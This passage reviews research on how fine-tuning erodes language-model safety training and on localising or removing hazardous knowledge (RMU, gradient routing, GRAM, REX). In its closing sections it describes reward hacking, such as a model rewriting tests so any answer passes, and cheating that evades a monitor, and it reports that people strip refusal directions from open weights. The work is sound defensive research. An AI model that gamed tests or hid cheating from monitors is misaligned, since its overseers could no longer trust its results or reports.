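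In their second experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how much each weight change overlapped with the high-curvature safety directions. When they trained all the weights, datasets that made the models more harmful generally produced changes with higher overlap. One exception was a set of 100 instruction examples chosen because they tend to damage safety. Training on it raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the overlap was not clearly higher than for harmless data.

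There was no clear relationship with LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may change which directions matter, or that the damage it causes may depend more on curvature. LoRA training on math left LLaMA's harmfulness essentially unchanged, at 1.10, so training does not always cause damage in practice.

Neither experiment tested the fourth-power law. To test it, researchers would need to measure safety repeatedly during training and check whether doubling the training time multiplied the early damage by about 16. They would also need to show that the first gradient was nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions and that $Hg$ was not. Springer and colleagues measured overlap only after training, when early and late causes can't be distinguished.

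Guo and colleagues found that curvature changes during fine-tuning, though not quite as the theory suggests. Safety training had made the curvature for refusals about 100 times smaller in most layers, leaving the model in a flatter region. After training on 100 harmless examples, this curvature rose 11.2-fold in the output weights of the last MLP, while the curvature for science questions rose 1.2-fold.

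The rise in curvature could be a result of the damage rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from the gradients for refusing, which are close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse and grow as refusal becomes less likely.

If sharp curvature caused the damage, training that seeks flatter regions should help. After 100 harmless examples, this training reduced unsafe answers from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama and from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen. After 5,000 examples, it made little difference in either model. LoRA did much better after 100 examples, with 2.4% unsafe answers in Llama and 4.5% in Qwen, but its protection also weakened with more training.

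### What a stronger method would need

Springer and colleagues conclude that a method should track the sensitive directions as they change and limit the curvature that bends training toward them. It would also have to do this for several safety behaviors at once. Sun and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to update protected directions regularly, although it protected general abilities rather than safeguards.

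*ONG* (2025) combines orthogonal gradient descent with the natural gradient, which uses curvature to rescale each step. Rescaling alone does not keep the protected directions up to date.

Springer and colleagues say that calculating the necessary curvature still takes too much computation. The full matrix $H$ is certainly too large to store for a language model, but the theory only requires the product $Hg$, which researchers can approximate by calculating the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, and calculating the gradient again. A developer could use this to check whether training is about to start moving the weights in directions that affect a safeguard, provided that the estimate of those sensitive directions is good enough.

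### Separate activity and separate weight changes

The cortical experiments measured angles between patterns of activity, while projection methods constrain changes in weights. In a linear layer, the two are closely related. Suppose training on one input adds $a x_1^{\top}$ to the weights and training on another adds $b x_2^{\top}$, where $a$ and $b$ are changes in the output. The overlap between these weight changes is

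$$(a \cdot b)\,(x_1 \cdot x_2).$$

If two inputs are orthogonal, their weight changes have zero overlap, and learning about one input leaves the response to the other unchanged. The overlap is also zero if the inputs are identical and the output changes are orthogonal, but then the second weight change alters the response to the first input. Orthogonal weight changes therefore do not guarantee that an old behavior will survive. Orthogonal activity does not guarantee it either, because activity in a late layer depends on weights in earlier layers, which other training may change.

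The motor cortex can keep preparation from causing movement, but its connections need not change between preparing a reach and making it. Safety training has to survive later training that changes the connections themselves. Cichon and Gan's experiment on mice is a closer comparison because learning also changes connections, but what the mice had already learned was protected by the use of different dendritic branches, not by orthogonal changes to shared synapses.

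## Giving hazardous knowledge and unwanted behavior their own parameters

Ordinary training spreads hazardous knowledge through the network, mixed with everything else. Projection might protect a safeguard, but it does not move that knowledge to where a developer can delete it. Developers can instead choose which parameters learn from hazardous text, much as a brain can store separate memories in separate cells.

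The simplest alternative is data filtering, which leaves hazardous documents out of the training data. It depends on good labels, which are hard to get. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) mentions a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with it would remove over 8% of the training data, more than half of it harmless. Filtering also produces a model with only one set of abilities, so a developer who wants one version with advanced virology for vetted laboratories and another without it for everyone else has to train two models.

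### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. One common method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), trains the model so that hazardous text pushes its internal activity toward a fixed random direction, while its activity on ordinary text stays close to the original. The model then does badly on questions about the hazardous topic, but most of the weights that held the knowledge may have barely changed.

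Suppose a million weights store facts about viruses, and the facts reach the output only through one other weight. Setting that one weight to zero hides all the facts, but a little training can restore the weight. If a developer deleted the million weights instead, the model would have to relearn the facts. Fine-tuning is therefore a good test of whether knowledge is gone. If the knowledge comes back after a little training, or after training on something unrelated, the removal method only hid it.

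Most unlearning methods don't remove hazardous knowledge from a model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried nine methods on three open models, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The most effective method that left the Qwen3.5 model usable was RMU, which lowered the model's biology score from 83% to 44%. They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with life-science material left out, and the score rose to 78%. The model can't have relearned much hazardous biology from that data, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.

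*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise concludes that current unlearning fails after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Resisting jailbreaks is a weaker standard than resisting fine-tuning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* points out that a new jailbreak can extract whatever information a method has left in the weights.

### How gradient routing works

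Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling where knowledge goes while the model first learns it. In its simplest form, gradient routing changes each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $L(x)$ is the loss on a piece of training data $x$ and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The mask $m_i(x)$ depends on the kind of data. It can be 1 for a weight that should learn from $x$ and 0 for a weight that should not. The whole network still runs as usual, so weights that don't learn from the data can still help to predict it. Cloud and colleagues' own version applies the masks slightly earlier, to the error signals that travel backward through chosen units.

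To remove knowledge, they add neurons to a network, route hazardous data to them during training, then delete those neurons and briefly fine-tune the rest to repair the damage. They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories, treating any story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland as hazardous.

Deleting the added neurons raised the loss on forest stories from 1.47, the level of an ordinary model, to 1.91. Relearning the stories was almost as hard for this model as for one never trained on them. In a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing, deletion had a negligible effect. Loss on all the other stories also rose, from 1.59 to 1.67, when forest stories made up 21% of the data, but this increase was negligible when they made up 5%.

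### Why unlabeled examples can follow labeled ones

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing hazardous text to its own module has an advantage over filtering it out, because of an effect they call absorption. Once labeled examples have taught a module to handle a topic, it becomes active on other text about that topic. Training on that text, even if it is unlabeled, then changes the module more than the rest of the network. Similarly, neurons in the brain become more excitable after joining one memory, which makes them more likely to join the next.

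The error-correcting rule shows how this could work. Suppose two units feed the same output. On virology text, a unit in the virology module has an activity of 2, and an ordinary unit has an activity of 0.5. The rule changes each unit's outgoing weight in proportion to its activity, and each change then affects the output in proportion to that activity again. The module's share of the correction is therefore

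$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 94\%.$$

Deleting the module would remove 94% of what the network learned from the unlabeled example. But if the ordinary unit were as active as the module, deletion would remove only half.

Cloud and colleagues found several signs of absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's residual stream, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. In a 700-million-parameter model, they routed 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small set of neurons. They then deleted those neurons, repaired the model and briefly retrained it on two passages about hazardous biology. After these steps, its loss on such text was 0.18 higher than before, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation hardly changed the result (0.17).

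However, before the repair, this deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.9, more than it raised the loss on hazardous text. The benefit of absorption was also small in the forest experiment. When Cloud and colleagues labeled only 60% of the forest stories, the loss after retraining was 1.53 with routing and 1.49 for a model trained without the labeled stories.

### Selective gradient masking

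Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. It reserves some MLP neurons and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) for the hazardous topic. What happens in training depends on the label:

| Training text | Parameters that run | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled hazardous | All | Reserved ones only |
| Unlabeled or uncertain | All | All |
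| Labeled ordinary | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

Training in the first row keeps labeled hazardous knowledge out of the rest of the network. Training in the last row teaches the model to work without the reserved parameters, so deleting them does less damage. Absorption can happen in the middle row, where training could change any parameter. This version lets error signals flow normally and discards only the unwanted weight changes, which disrupts learning less than Cloud and colleagues' version does.

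In the first experiment, the developers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. They also left a growing share of the Spanish text unlabeled, all of which a filter would let into the training data. Whenever some Spanish was unlabeled, selective gradient masking removed the language more thoroughly than filtering did.

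To measure how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues estimated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, an ordinary model would need 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

These figures may be too favorable. A model can get a high loss on Spanish just by giving Spanish words extremely low probabilities, without having lost much knowledge of the language. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in the leakage measurements. English and Spanish also share few words, so they should be easier to separate than vaccine research and weapons research.

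Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. In a trained model, unlabeled Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved parameters than in the others. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. They suggest that the direction of these updates may matter as well as their size.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment was more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so an article about medicine could contain a lot of unlabeled biology. The researchers compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

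Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the strict filter did, but less than the weak one. Its compute penalty was about 6%, meaning an ordinary model could have reached the same loss on general topics with about 6% less computation. The penalty was larger in the Spanish experiment with 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, where the final model was only as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

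Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it performed as well on biology as a model trained on all the data.

| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning took about two thirds of that amount after selective gradient masking but less than a tenth after RMU. This is strong evidence that masking removed knowledge that RMU only hid. It is weaker evidence that masking works better than filtering, because a model that is slightly worse at everything also relearns more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, the later stages of relearning looked the same as after weak filtering.

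### One module for each hazard

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several hazards in one model. Their method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module to every MLP for each hazardous subject. If $E_1$ is the ordinary MLP and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, the layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

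where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model. Filtering would require 16 separate runs.

When the model trains on virology text, the ordinary MLP and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text. The rest of the network learns from only some of it (half of the batches in the main experiment). Letting the rest of the network learn from this text makes the full model better at virology, but also stores some virology knowledge in the shared weights. On ordinary text, the developers sometimes switch on a random module, so that the model works well with or without it.

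Roland and colleagues measure knowledge by a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and find the point in training when its loss on a subject matched the tested model's. A ratio of 0.6 means the tested model does as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through training. Small improvements in loss take more and more computation late in training, so the ratio shows differences that would be hard to see in the raw loss.

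They began by training a 26-million-parameter model on children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had modules. For one of the four topics, the ratio was 0.61 with the module off, close to the 0.65 of a model never trained on such stories. The ratio doesn't fall to zero because a model that knows English can predict much of any story. On the other 44 topics, the ratios were 0.94 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering.

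Next, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialized code. GRAM matched filtering on both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it removed. The removal also held up when they fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. After MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's answers on a topic as uncertain as possible, the same fine-tuning recovered most of the lost ability. An attacker with much more data could partly restore the knowledge even after filtering.

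Training with GRAM took no more computation than one ordinary run, while filtering needed a separate run for each of the five versions compared. Each active module makes the MLPs 10% larger, and a developer who wants to offer every version has to store all four modules.

LoRA did equally well in this test. Roland and colleagues trained an ordinary model without the hazardous data, froze it, and then trained a small LoRA adapter on each hazardous subject. A developer with complete labels can therefore isolate a subject without gradient routing, as long as they can train on it after the rest of the training.

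### Combined modules and missing labels

GRAM had an advantage over LoRA in two situations, one of which was combining modules. With all four GRAM modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on. Combining the LoRA adapters made the model worse at every subject. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

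GRAM's second advantage appeared when half of the labels were removed. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled data as ordinary, so about half of the virology text trained the shared weights. GRAM ran and trained all its modules on unlabeled data. The average compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both alternatives.

This supports absorption, but Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to consistently miss one kind of document, such as a hazardous method described in the language of brewing. If no labeled examples resemble those documents, the module may not be active on them and could fail to absorb them.

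Roland and colleagues also compared the methods at seven model sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters. As models grew, GRAM, LoRA and filtering all left them further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. That is encouraging, but a larger model with virology removed still predicts virology text better than a smaller one does. They also did only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

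No one has tested GRAM in a model as large as those leading companies now release, or measured its effect on practical tasks rather than next-word prediction. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, the company does not use GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it will. The modules also might not stay separate when a developer trains the model to be a chat assistant, because that training could teach the shared weights some of what the modules contain.

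### Moving hazardous knowledge out of a finished model

The original form of gradient routing has to start before the model learns the hazardous knowledge. Jin and colleagues instead tried to move knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model had already learned. They aimed to make some experts removable, whereas some other mixture-of-experts designs specialize experts to make them easier to interpret.

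The REX method adds eight new experts to every layer. Each is a copy of an existing expert that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. REX weakens the originals and trains the model further. During this training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while ordinary text runs through and updates only the old ones. Two penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep ordinary text away from them. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to hide any hazardous knowledge that remains.

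The results for Qwen3.5 show how much each step contributes.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 79.4% |
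| As above, but fine-tuned with the new experts back in place, then deleted again | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the experts left most of the hazardous knowledge in the model. RMU then cut the score by another 30 points, but fine-tuning returned it to 63.0%, almost exactly its level after deletion. Fine-tuning therefore recovered the knowledge that RMU had hidden, but not what was lost with the experts. The same thing happened in a second model, Intern-S2. Fine-tuning undid only some of RMU's effect in the third model, Gemma 4, and in tests on cybersecurity.

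The last row gives the result that Jin and colleagues emphasize. When the new experts are in place during fine-tuning, the router keeps sending related text to them, so any knowledge that returns tends to end up in them. But this helps only when the developer does the fine-tuning before release. Anyone who downloads the released model gets it without those experts, so the 63.0% in the row above is a better guide to what they could recover by fine-tuning it.

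Relocation also removed useful knowledge. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU score, though they made up 15% of the questions. Still, no other method in the comparison kept as much of its effect through fine-tuning, and REX didn't require training a model from scratch.

### Giving cheating its own parameters

A model can also learn unwanted behavior without getting it from a document. In reinforcement learning, it may find ways to earn a high reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to solve a programming problem might rewrite the test so that any answer passes. Developers can use a monitor to detect this, but penalizing what the monitor flags can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

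*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor only to decide which parameters learn. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of neurons to every MLP: a retain adapter for wanted behavior and a forget adapter for unwanted behavior. Both are on while the model attempts the task. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength. Otherwise, both learn. The flag never lowers the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding its cheating.

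At the same time, with the forget adapter off, the developers train the model on a separate set of similar tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat. This helps ensure that the model still works after they delete the adapter.

Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, using arithmetic puzzles that the model could cheat on in three ways, only one of which the monitor detected. Before deletion, the model cheated in that way on up to 38% of attempts. After deletion, it almost never cheated in any of the three ways. When cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. As a control, they trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one. That model solved as many puzzles but still cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing was responsible for the lower cheating rate.

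The undetected kinds of cheating never became common, so the result doesn't show that the forget adapter absorbed them. The model was already earning its reward from the kind the monitor could detect, so training put little pressure on it to find another. Smaller tests on six toy tasks are more informative. In some of them, the model kept cheating in undetected ways throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still reduced this more than any other method did. In those tests, however, the developers also penalized some of the flagged cheating, so the benefit did not come from routing alone.

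In the largest experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the solutions cheated, and only a fifth of those were labeled as cheating. The researchers then told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while the one trained without routing cheated on about 80% of tasks and the one trained only on honest solutions cheated on about 30%. Because GRAFT did better than the latter, it may have removed some of the model's existing ability or willingness to cheat. Ward and colleagues point out that refusing to follow an instruction is not always desirable. Each method had only one training run, and most methods produced models that rarely cheated unless told to.

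Absorption may not be the main reason that GRAFT works. When the forget adapter already makes cheating likely, the model as a whole predicts undetected examples of cheating better, so training on them causes smaller updates everywhere, including in the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues can't yet tell how much each effect contributes. In their exploratory tests, updates did not separate clearly between the two adapters, although they had separated clearly in Shilov and colleagues' model.

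Deleting GRAFT's forget adapter may also remove useful skills, because both adapters learn from unflagged attempts. If the model comes to cheat on every attempt, it has no honest solutions to learn from. Deleting the adapter may also fail to remove undetected cheating if it has little in common with the detected kind.

### Which hazards and safeguards fit this approach

All of these methods require someone to name the hazard and label at least some examples of it. Absorption reduces the number of labels needed, but developers still have to know what to look for. A developer who discovers a new hazard after training has no module to delete, although REX might move some of the knowledge later. The labels also apply to training text, not to users, so a toxicologist and a poisoner who send the same question get the same version of the model unless the developer has vetted them.

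A capable model might also work out what a developer has removed, or learn it from documents that a user supplies. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have this weakness, as filtering does. A reply to the same objection on the LessWrong version of Roland and colleagues' paper accepts the problem but argues that removal still helps. The user has to supply a lot of virology for the model to reason from, which takes more computation, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for such material. People who download a model and run it themselves still have to supply the material, but the company can't watch for it.

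Removing hazardous knowledge can also remove useful knowledge, as the drop in REX's biology and health scores shows. GRAM addresses this by keeping the module for users who need it, such as vaccine researchers. This works only if the hazardous knowledge can be separated from the rest. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon. A module that held all of that knowledge would leave the public version poor at biology, while a narrower module would leave much of the hazard in the shared weights.

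A removable part is a poor place for a safeguard. Every version of a model has to recognize harmful requests on every subject, so a developer would never want to switch that ability off, but anyone with the weights could, just as people already remove refusal directions. A developer could instead leave the safeguard in the main weights and confine later training to an adapter, as LoRA does, but Guo and colleagues found that refusal can still weaken. Deleting the adapter would restore the safeguard, but the model would also lose what it learned from the new data.
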